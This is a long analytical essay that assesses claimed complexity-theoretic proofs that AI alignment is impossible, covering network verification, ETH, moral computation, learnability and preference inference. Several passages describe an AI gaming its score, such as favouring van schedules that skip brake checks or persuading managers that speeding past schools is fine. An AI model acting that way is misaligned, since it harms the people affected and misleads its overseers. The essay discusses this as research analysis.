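*The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao's 2025 paper with five supposed proofs of impossibility, claims that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete. This is correct for neural networks, as the van-door example shows. But Yao says the paper's results need only minimal assumptions about a system's expressiveness, meaning its ability to produce any pattern of yes and no answers on some number m of inputs. Expressiveness alone doesn't make checking hard, because a table with m rows can hold any such pattern and a checker can read the rows. Checking becomes hard when a short description fixes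 the behaviour on a vast number of inputs. The 250-unit network, for example, covers about a million billion combinations of 0s and 1s.

Yao also assumes that an AI is safe only if somebody has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any input, however unlikely. Yao defends this standard by arguing that society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful, and also says that verification stays coNP-complete even if some error is allowed.

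One of its definitions, however, allows no error. A system has "ε-robust safety" if it avoids catastrophe on every input and on everything within a distance ε of that input. Since the nearby points are inputs too, this is the same as being safe on every input, whatever the value of ε. Elsewhere Yao defines alignment error as the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely. A limit on that share would allow some error and make checking much easier, because the number of tests needed wouldn't depend on the size of the network. Suppose a company can accept unsafe behaviour on 0.1% of inputs. It tests the system on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from those the system will receive in use. If the system acts safely on all of them, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe behaviour is below 0.1%.

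Deciding exactly whether the rate is above or below 0.1% would still be hard, but few companies need to know that. A more serious weakness is that sampling covers only inputs like the ones in the sample, and an attacker looking for the password will not choose inputs at random. Sampling also requires too many tests to be practical when the acceptable rate is very low. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion uses takes about three billion tests.

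Yao's other arguments are weaker. The paper opens with what it calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for good behaviour. But to train a safe system they need examples covering every rule, and the paper claims that only a full list of rules could supply those. But people can judge examples without such a list. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a cat, and very few could write a rule that works for every photograph. The paradox does show that a set of examples may have gaps.

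A similar argument concerns disasters, which are too rare to provide much training data. Yao calls needing many examples of rare events a contradiction. Airlines create such examples by simulating engine failures when they train pilots, although a simulator can leave out the failure that eventually happens.

Yao further claims that the rules of safety contain too much incompressible information for any feasible network to store. The paper's survey of earlier work contradicts this claim by describing safety as "a highly compressible concept". Yao's last claim is that training for capability generally makes a system less safe, but this depends on what the system learns. For example, a scheduler that learns how far a loaded van travels before it stops becomes both more capable and safer.

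### How verifiers check networks

Yao concludes that no system can be both an AI and safety-critical in the engineering sense. Katz and colleagues had already tested their method, Reluplex, on networks that came close to being both. These networks advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and uses 300 ReLUs to score five possible manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues proved that dozens of these networks never score "no action needed" as the best option when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

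An exact verifier relies on each ReLU being either off, when it outputs 0, or on, when it passes its total along unchanged. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to weighted sums, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can determine whether any input that produces that pattern of states breaks the rule. But 300 ReLUs have about 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one. Like the programs that solved the Swedish tour, the verifier uses bounds to rule out huge groups of patterns at once.

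Suppose a network has two ReLUs that both compute max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1, and its output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, and a verifier has to prove that it never exceeds 0.5. A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so it can show only that the output lies between −1 and 1, which is not enough. It then splits the inputs at 0.5. In each half, each ReLU's range is only 0.5 wide, so the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. These two short calculations prove the rule for infinitely many inputs.

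Calculating bounds once is fast and sound but often inconclusive. Adding enough splits of the right kind makes the method complete, but the number of splits can grow exponentially. α-β-CROWN can run with or without splits, although Agarwal lists it only as a fast, incomplete tool.

The amount of work depends heavily on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the range of inputs the verifier checks. If only 20 of the 300 are in doubt, there are at most about a million patterns. This helps explain why the tools in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for network verifiers, can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These tools typically check whether any slight change to one particular picture would change the network's label for it, and a slight change leaves most of the ReLUs in the same state. Checking a property over all possible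 pictures is much harder, and the property itself is hard to state, because nobody has a precise specification of which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign.

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and people want to prove much broader properties of them, such as that no prompt would lead to harmful advice. Nobody is close to doing so. NP-hardness alone can't explain why verifiers can check the 300-unit aircraft networks but not these models, because the same theorem covers the family that the aircraft networks belong to.

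### The exponential-time hypothesis

Proving that a check is NP-hard does not establish how long it will take. Even if P and NP differ, the best method for an NP-hard problem might need only slightly more than polynomial time. Yao's warning that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe therefore needs a stronger assumption. The usual one was the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the worst 3-SAT puzzles take exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced it in 1999.

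Solving 3-SAT by trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. By August 2026, researchers had cut this to about 1.307ⁿ, or 2 to the power 0.386n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online collection of open problems. For 100 variables, that is roughly 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰. Under ETH, the exponent could shrink further, but not below some fixed positive multiple of n. Because 3-SAT can be reduced to checking a neural network, every sound and complete checker would also need exponential time on some networks if ETH is true.

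OpenAI's October algorithm would beat this lower bound, and so would one that Anthropic published the same month. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal research version of its Claude model. In the title, $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. Both algorithms also count all the solutions to a puzzle, which is harder than finding one. OpenAI's does so with polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. It also works for clauses of any fixed length, so it refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis too, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity.

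The gain may appear only on extremely large puzzles. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is n·log log n/√(log n), multiplied by a constant that the notation omits. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the new guarantee would beat the old 1.307ⁿ only for puzzles with more than about 10¹⁶⁸ variables. A different constant could greatly change this threshold.

### The state of the expert review

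Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review of the claims with Ryan Williams of MIT, who told AFP in an interview published in The Standard that he had never fully believed the hypothesis. Paturi said in the same interview that a company's announcement "cannot substitute for the community's assessment". The University of California San Diego described the review on 19 November. On 3 December, however, Eurasia Review warned that taking part in the review does not mean certifying the result, and it still described the algorithms as claims.

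The evidence that ETH is false is nevertheless strong. Both companies released versions of their proofs for the Lean verifier, although, as Eurasia Review points out, people still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means what the authors say. Other researchers have found simpler arguments. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs within days, and in November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Specialists can check a proof of that length by hand much more easily. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (John D. Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass's statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem and work out the details.

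### What a refutation would change

Without ETH, the claim that checking networks takes exponential time in the worst case loses its main support. Fortnow notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, but researchers would have to find other grounds for them. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relayed a report in WIRED.

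The central claims of Agarwal and Yao about checking networks survive, because they depend on P and NP being different and not on ETH.

The new algorithms don't make networks easier to check either, because translating the question into 3-SAT makes it much larger, as it does with the travelling salesman problem. The aircraft networks each have about 13,000 weights, and a 3-SAT puzzle must describe every multiplication digit by digit. That takes something like a thousand variables per multiplication, or 13 million in all. Even if a new algorithm reduced the exponent to a thousandth of the number of variables, it would only be guaranteed to finish within about 2 to the power 13,000 steps. Trying every possible input, which consists of five 32-bit numbers, would take 2 to the power 160 runs of the network. That is also hopeless, but it is far less work.

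Whether P equals NP is still an open question because the new algorithms are so far from polynomial time. For a puzzle with a million variables, an n³ algorithm takes about 2^60 steps, while OpenAI's bound, with the hidden constant again set to 1, would be about 2^970,000 steps. Fortnow explains that even finding a subexponential-time algorithm for every problem in NP, a much weaker goal than P = NP, would require a far larger improvement on 3-SAT than this one.

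If P equals NP, a sound and complete checker for these networks could run in polynomial time, though it might still be too slow to be useful. Developers would also have to give it a precise rule to check, and they don't have one for most of what people want from a language model.

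## Proofs that finding the best action is intractable

Even if developers had a precise rule that scored every outcome, their AI would still have to find the action with the highest score, which can itself be an NP-hard problem. The strongest version of the travelling salesman argument is that an aligned AI must do what is best, and no computer can work out what that is in time.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke finds intractable problems in three families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an action by its results, deontology by whether it obeys moral rules, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

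### Choosing among projects that interact

To simplify the problem, Stenseke first assumes that the machine has an oracle that instantly reports how good the result of any plan would be. To choose one action from a list of n, the machine queries the oracle n times and picks the action with the best result. The problem gets harder when the machine can combine actions, because a combination may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

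For example, a town council might be deciding which of three projects to fund. After costs, a clinic is worth 2 points, a visiting nurse 3 and a bus route −1. Funding the clinic and the bus route together adds 5 points, because more patients can get to the clinic. Funding the clinic and the nurse together subtracts 4 points, because they would treat the same people.

| Projects funded | Points |
|---|---|
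| None | 0 |
| Bus | −1 |
| Clinic and nurse | 1 |
| Clinic | 2 |
| Bus and nurse | 2 |
| Nurse | 3 |
| All three | 5 |
| Clinic and bus | 6 |

If the council funds every project that is worthwhile on its own, it gets the clinic and the nurse and scores 1 point. The best plan includes a bus route that does not seem worthwhile on its own.

With n projects there are 2ⁿ possible plans. Thirty projects give about a billion plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 37 years to check all the plans for 60 projects. (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years.) The number of plans grows even faster if the order of the actions matters. Excluding the plan of doing nothing, four actions make 15 plans if order is irrelevant and 64 if it matters.

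If the values follow no pattern, no machine can avoid this search, because any plan it hasn't asked about might be the best. The council's values do follow a pattern, since a short list of single values and pair effects determines all of them, but the problem is still NP-hard. Finding the largest group of people on a list such that no two of them are enemies is a known NP-hard problem. It becomes a council's problem if each person is a project worth 1 point and each pair of enemies funded together subtracts 2 points. Dropping one of two funded enemies loses 1 point and recovers at least 2, so the best plan is the largest group without enemies.

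This reduction works only if the projects can interact in any pattern. If they lie along a road and each affects only the next one, the council can find the best choice by working along the road, tracking the best total so far with the latest project funded and the best total without it. For sixty projects, this takes a couple of hundred additions.

### Uncertainty, rules and character

Real agents have no oracle to tell them what their actions will cause, so they must estimate it. Stenseke considers Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each event to the events that make it more or less likely. Calculating an exact probability from such a network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The calculation is fast if the events form a simple chain, but Stenseke points out that the real causes may not be so simple.

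Acting in a changing world is even harder. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has more children than babysitters and must keep deciding whom to watch, while the unwatched children misbehave. The general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard. Determining whether the best policy would achieve anything at all is also PSPACE-hard, which rules out a fast method that guarantees a good approximation. Finding the best policy is undecidable for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans for an unlimited future.

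Rules can take much less computation to apply. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues on judging whether a given plan is morally permissible. For one kind of deontology, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, because a program can check each action against the rules. The same judgement is coNP-complete for principles about avoiding harm, and PSPACE-complete for utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that seeks the greatest total well-being. But some rules are harder to apply. Applying Kant's requirement to act only on principles that everyone could adopt involves working out what would happen if everyone did. Even applying "do not deceive" requires judging which advertisements are deceptive.

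Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a learning problem, because people are supposed to acquire good character through experience. The difficulty is that a learner can need an enormous number of examples if the examples come from an unhelpful source.

These results support Stenseke's conclusion about *perfect* moral machines. They would count against alignment only if an aligned AI had to find the best action every time, and few developers or users intend that. Stenseke notes that even Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the classic utilitarians, offered their principle as a standard for judging actions rather than as a procedure for choosing them.

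### Whether the proofs prove too much

People face the same problems, and their brains are slower than computers. Yet there are competent doctors and sensible town councils, so people can act well without finding the best action. Stenseke accepts that the computational limits apply to people too, and suggests using them to work out what a moral theory can reasonably require of anyone.

The same reasoning would suggest that science is intractable too. *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), by Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, models the task of inferring from a system's behaviour what processes could have produced it. They found this task intractable even with perfect data, and in some versions uncomputable, as *Intractability in Cognitive Science: Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025) explains. Yet psychologists have learned a good deal about memory and vision by working on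 particular cases.

People can act well without solving these problems exactly, so acting well doesn't require exact solutions. That leaves open whether developers can make an AI behave as well as a decent person. Human behaviour is also an imperfect model, because many people act badly when they have a lot of power and nobody can stop them.

### A theorem about learning to be human-like

Some researchers reply that we can't infer from people what engineers can build. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by machine learning is intractable.

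They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She succeeds if she has a reasonable chance of producing a program that picks a behaviour a human might show slightly more often than random choice would. The proof that no fast method achieves even this goes roughly as follows:

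1. Start from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled yes or no, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program labels them all correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
3. Give it the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
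4. Run it several times and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best one clearly beats guessing, a good program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no good program.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that looks human-like but would fail a proper test.

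Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap at the third step. The labels there come from a mathematical puzzle, not from people, so a method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. Guerzhoy explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof requires the method to learn from *any* source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof shows that there are such sources from which no fast method can learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

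He tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection. Every step still holds, so learning to label those photographs would be intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

This objection defeats the proof as it stands. The claim that the real problem must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because her conditions are ideal, also fails. Her data are cleaner than real data, but in the proof they can follow patterns that human behaviour may never show, which could make her task harder than the real one.

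One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard patterns. Guerzhoy doubts this. If the examples include what people write down at each step, they become easier to learn from. If the examples omit these steps, the task may be impossible to learn, but so is predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key, and that doesn't make human intelligence unlearnable. He also points out that real learning methods suit some kinds of data better than others. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure that works well for pictures. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

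Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds another argument: if physical processes on Earth produced human minds, and producing such minds is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is less convincing, because intractability doesn't rule out solving a single case. Evolution produced human minds over billions of years without learning from anyone's examples, and that doesn't show how long engineers would need.

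*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the other side of the debate in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, repeats the warning against mistaking AI systems for minds.

The behaviour of current systems casts doubt on the theorem's interpretation, though not on the theorem itself. Random strings of letters almost never form a sentence, so a chatbot that gives a plausible reply to an everyday question is already far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that chatbots' likeness to people disappears under rigorous tests. Such tests do find differences, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still beat chance easily. They could also reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex without limit. No existing chatbot could then refute the theorem, but it also couldn't support a forecast about the next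 few decades.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, because people are complex systems that no model can capture, and they act in open-ended surroundings whose past is a poor guide to their future. They reject rising test scores as evidence to the contrary, because the questions may have been in the training data and companies optimise for the tests. This objection is often fair, but it doesn't explain the new 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic credits to a version of Claude, since the question was still open and no test contained the answer. The algorithm doesn't refute their main argument, however, because mathematics is not the kind of open-ended setting they have in mind.

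Even if either argument were sound, it would not settle whether alignment is possible, because an AI doesn't have to be human-like to be dangerous or safe. For example, a van scheduler can keep to speed limits more reliably than any human driver.

### Getting round a hard problem

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, addresses a related argument, that hard problems will keep AI from ever becoming much more powerful than people. Gwern replies that a proof of hardness usually concerns an exact method that works on every case, and that an agent can often do without one. The town council could use several of the essay's suggestions:

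- Approximate: accept a good plan, as people do when they plan long delivery routes.
- Specialise: use a method that exploits how the town's projects actually interact.
- Randomise: start from many random plans, improve each one by adding or dropping projects, and keep the best.
- Change the problem: divide 60 projects among six districts so that projects in different districts don't affect each other. This leaves 6 × 1,024 plans to check instead of a billion billion.

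Changing the problem is often the most effective approach. For example, warehouse owners who want robots to find their way can put barcodes on the floor instead of waiting for robots that see as well as people.

Gwern also argues that small advantages add up. By the usual rating formula, a leading chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess generalized to boards of any size is a very hard problem, but the program can beat Carlsen without solving it, because it only has to make fewer mistakes than he does.

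The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* overstates the case when it claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Cryptographers deliberately choose hard cases, and an agent can work around a hard problem much more easily when nobody has chosen the cases to be hard.

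### Whether alignment tolerates approximation

The best reply to Gwern is that these methods work for capability but may not work for alignment. A chess program can play a slightly inferior move and still win, and its developers can see when it loses. An almost aligned AI might do something irreversible, and its developers might not notice until it is too late. Stenseke asks whether people would settle for less than the best in a matter of life and death, and notes that learning by trial and error is dangerous when some errors are catastrophic.

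Suppose the council's best plan is worth 1,000 points, and the score counts flooding a village as a loss of 10,000. A plan that scores at least 900 can't flood the village unless its other benefits are worth at least 10,900 points. So if the score gives harm its full weight, the council won't overlook serious harm by settling for an approximate answer, but will mostly lose some benefits.

Even approximating the best answer can be intractable. When projects can interact in any pattern, guaranteeing half the best score is NP-hard. But the council can always fund nothing, which floods no villages and requires no computation. In cases like this, the hardness of the problem limits what the AI can achieve but doesn't stop it from being safe. The reply is stronger where no harmless default exists. A self-driving ambulance, an example Stenseke mentions, can't stop while it computes, because its patient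 may die. It may have to choose quickly between two kinds of harm, and a poor approximation could kill someone.

The reply is strongest when the score leaves something out. A fleet of vans might have a billion possible schedules, of which one in a million skips brake checks, and a score that rewards the saving but ignores the danger. A schedule picked at random would almost certainly be safe. But an AI that looks for the highest score will favour the thousand schedules that skip the checks, and the better it searches, the more likely it is to find one. A score that is right 99.9999% of the time would be excellent for capability, but here a capable search makes the rare mistake the usual outcome. The hardness of optimisation helps a little, since a weaker search might never reach those schedules.

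Hidden failures are also a real difference, though complexity theory doesn't explain it. Developers can't correct an AI for mistakes they never see, but capability isn't always visible either. Engineers can't design bridges by trial and error, so they use approximations that err on the safe side, such as assuming heavier traffic than the bridge will ever carry. An AI could similarly leave a wide margin wherever it is unsure that a plan is safe. But engineers' margins work because they know what makes bridges fall down. AI developers understand much less about what could make a capable system cause harm, so they don't know how wide the margin should be or what it should cover.

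## Lower bounds on learning and communicating human values

Developers could ask the people an AI affects what it should avoid, but those people care about many things, disagree with each other, and can answer only a limited number of questions. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove how much information people and AI systems must exchange, and what an AI cannot learn about people no matter how long it observes them.

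### How much people and AIs must tell each other

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them people and some AIs, about M objectives, such as punctuality or safety near schools. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents don't know exactly which situation they are in. Each has some private information, and they may start with different beliefs about which situations are likely. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

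Messages help because they rule out situations. If a manager reports that she expects today's schedule to score 0.7, the scheduler can discard every situation in which she would have reported something else. Its own expectation may then change, and she learns something new from its next message. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that if two agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on how many situations are possible. Nayebi doesn't assume shared starting beliefs, since an AI is unlikely to start with the same beliefs as everyone it works for.

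*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the latest bounds. In these bounds, D is the number of possible situations, and ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are, from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Agents and method | Cost, leaving out constant factors |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power, any method | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| The same, if talking leaves beliefs no further apart than they began | At least MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
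| The same, if each bit shifts beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first settle on shared starting beliefs | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Unlimited computing power, Nayebi's algorithm | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

The lower bounds describe the worst case. The agents in the model are ideal (rational, honest and cooperative), but their values are the hardest possible to agree on.

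### An example in bits

Suppose that four managers and an AI scheduler have to agree on three objectives, to within 0.01 and with 95% probability. In the 2025 version of the proof, each pair of agents needs at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits per objective, which here is log₂(0.95/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. The logarithm appears because each further bit can at best halve the remaining disagreement. Five agents form ten pairs, so the minimum for all three objectives is 10 × 3 × 5.6, or about 167 bits, roughly the amount in a 21-letter text message.

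The M in the bound comes from counting each objective separately, and the N² comes from counting pairs, of which there are N(N − 1)/2. Putting the same numbers into MN² log₂(1/ε) gives about 500 bits, but the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it does not establish 500 bits as the minimum.

Nayebi's proof may count too many pairs. It adds up the bits for every pair, as if nothing one pair says could help another. But if each manager is within 0.005 of the scheduler, any two managers are within 0.01 of each other, so four conversations might be enough instead of ten. This matters more for larger groups. With a thousand people, one AI and a hundred objectives, counting every pair gives about 280 million bits. If people supplied them all by answering a yes-or-no question every five seconds, each person would spend almost 400 hours answering. If each person has to agree only with the AI,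 the minimum falls to about 46 minutes each.

The bound grows only in proportion to M, so it makes alignment impractical only if M is astronomically large. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every possible situation, and the paper's claim that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" rests on cases like this. The paper doesn't show that human values require so many objectives. People's values overlap a good deal, and someone who learns that vans should slow down near schools can guess that they should also slow down near playgrounds. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of this information, and Nayebi suggests that such training may leave only a small distance between its starting beliefs and people's.

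### What happens when there are too many situations

The third bound in the table includes D, which can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no details distinguish about a billion situations. With ν at 0.1, the five agents would need to exchange about 8 billion bits, or a gigabyte, up to a constant that depends on how far one bit can shift beliefs. With 100 details, the figure is about 10³¹ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store.

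This bound holds only for agents that settle on shared starting beliefs in one particular way, and the proof again uses an awkward case. If the details were independent, like separate coin flips, the agents could discuss 100 details instead of 2¹⁰⁰ situations. Nayebi gives independence as an example of structure that simplifies the calculations, but doubts that any real problem is so simple. Real problems often have some such structure, though. For example, a manager can say that vans should slow down on ice without listing every icy street.

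The upper bound guarantees that the agents will eventually agree. In Nayebi's algorithm, they exchange expectations until their beliefs are compatible with a shared starting point, then adopt that starting point and continue until their expectations are close enough. The same bound holds even if the agents report only "high", "medium" or "low". But the bound is very loose. For the managers and their scheduler, with a thousand possible situations, the formula gives about 8.4 trillion messages before any constant factor. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched, which is fair for how they grow with D under the third row's conditions, but they leave almost entirely open how many messages the five agents would need.

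### Agents that have to estimate

Unlike the agents considered so far, a real agent has limited computing power and can't calculate exactly what a message implies, so Nayebi lets it estimate by sampling. To interpret the manager's latest message, the scheduler samples possible situations and works out what she would have said in each. That depends on how she would have understood the previous message, which the scheduler also has to estimate by sampling, and so on back to the start of the conversation. If it draws B samples at each level, a conversation of k messages takes roughly Bᵏ samples. Agreement to within 0.01 requires B to be at least 4,000, so even ten messages would take about 10³⁶ samples.

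The number of messages therefore appears in the exponent of Nayebi's upper bound for these agents, which is M × T × (Bˣ + Bʸ). T is the time it takes all the agents to draw and score a sample, x is N²D times a logarithmic factor, and y is 9M²N⁷/(δε)², where δ is the share of the permitted failure probability that Nayebi sets aside for the last stage of the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, two agents start with the same beliefs, have one objective and need to agree only to within ½. An outside observer must also find it hard to tell them from perfect reasoners. The upper bound in this case is a number with about 19 trillion digits.

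That number is an upper bound on how long one algorithm could take, so agreement may need far less time.

Nayebi does prove a lower bound for agents that rely on sampling, using rare events. Suppose the manager and the scheduler have the same beliefs about everything except brake failure on an icy hill, which comes up once in ten million samples. They need about ten million samples before either is likely to notice the difference. In general, if their beliefs differ by ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they send the first message. Nayebi then makes the event so rare that ν shrinks like e⁻ᴰ, which raises the lower bound to M × T × eᴰ, up to a constant, where T covers only drawing the samples. With 100 situations (D = 100), eᴰ is about 10⁴³.

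Like Agarwal's statistical barrier, this limit applies to learning by sampling. The manager can get around it by asking about the brakes directly, but she has to think of them first, and a system with a billion possible failures has many that nobody will think of. An event with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never happen by chance, so most people could ignore it unless a capable AI is searching for high scores and the rare situation has one, as with the schedules that skip brake checks.

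Nayebi concludes from these bounds that "reward hacking", in which an AI exploits a gap between the score and what people want, is "globally inevitable". The proof supports the weaker claim that limited sampling will leave some gaps. Whether an AI exploits them depends on whether it can reach the situations where they occur and gains anything by doing so.

### Agreeing on fewer values

The paper's practical advice is to agree on a short list of values and focus on the situations where mistakes would do the most damage. In a June 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi repeated that people should "pick small objective sets", and in separate work has proposed one for keeping an AI open to correction. All these results set a minimum on the work alignment requires, but they don't show that it is impossible. Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle" if developers limit the objectives and use the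 structure of the task.

A short list is easy to agree on, but it may omit an important objective, as the company's list omitted speed near schools. Keeping the list short seems safest when it sets limits on what the AI may do, because leaving out an objective matters less if the AI has little freedom to damage it.

The model also measures only agreement. An AI could agree with everyone about what is good and still not do it. An AI that persuaded the managers that speeding past schools is fine would count as a success, because the test is whether the agents' expectations end up close together.

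### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Nayebi's agents can report how good they expect an outcome to be. People often find this hard, so in another approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, the AI infers what they want from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A driver who skips lunch every day may not want lunch, or may want it but plan the day badly.

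Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine a person's preferences. They model a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

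Suppose that a driver slows down near schools and skips lunch. Here are three readings:

| Reading | What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To slow down and to skip lunch | Always picks the most wanted action |
| Perfectly irrational | To speed past schools and to eat lunch | Always picks the least wanted action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does the same things whatever the goal |

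The fourth reading, and the sensible one, is that the driver cares about children and is bad at making time for lunch. All four fit everything the driver does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data won't help. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards.

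The choice between readings matters because an AI that accepted the perfectly irrational reading would try to help by getting the van past the school faster. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, it cannot rule out some set of wants under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

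Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reading. They argue that it favours the wrong ones:

1. A reward function and a planner together determine the behaviour. A program that describes both therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour alone.
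2. Each of the three readings in the table needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two more. For instance, the rational reading adds "the driver wants to do exactly this". These readings are about as short as any can be.
3. The sensible reading must also describe which actions were mistakes and why, so it is probably longer.
4. Even if the sensible reading were the shortest, its opposite would be nearly as short. Putting one minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

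The fourth step is the hardest to avoid. For every plausible account of what someone wants, there is an equally simple account in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is not a complete proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading is a single character. They assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely. However, someone would already need to know the right answer to invent a language that favours it.

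### Learning with a few assumptions

An AI can learn what people want if its developers add assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest that people share many of them, since people often agree on when someone is being irrational. The very weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random is enough to rule out the perfectly irrational driver.

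The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. This works if mistakes are random. But if the driver forgets lunch every day, an AI using this assumption will conclude that the driver doesn't want lunch. Other researchers have therefore modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention work in which an AI learns how people plan, assuming that people are close to noisily rational and that the AI knows what they were trying to do in some examples.

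A delivery company could obtain such examples by asking drivers to reach an address as fast as possible. If the drivers keep choosing the main road when side streets are quicker, the AI learns that they underestimate traffic. It can then allow for this on ordinary days, when their goals are unknown. This also assumes that drivers make the same mistakes when nobody has set them a goal.

The theorem also applies to asking people what they want. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, and "I want lunch" is evidence of wanting lunch only if people usually mean what they say. That is a reasonable assumption, and people make it about one another all the time. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions. Developers can still make some, but watching people more closely will not reveal whether those assumptions are right.

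### Advice that an attacker can read

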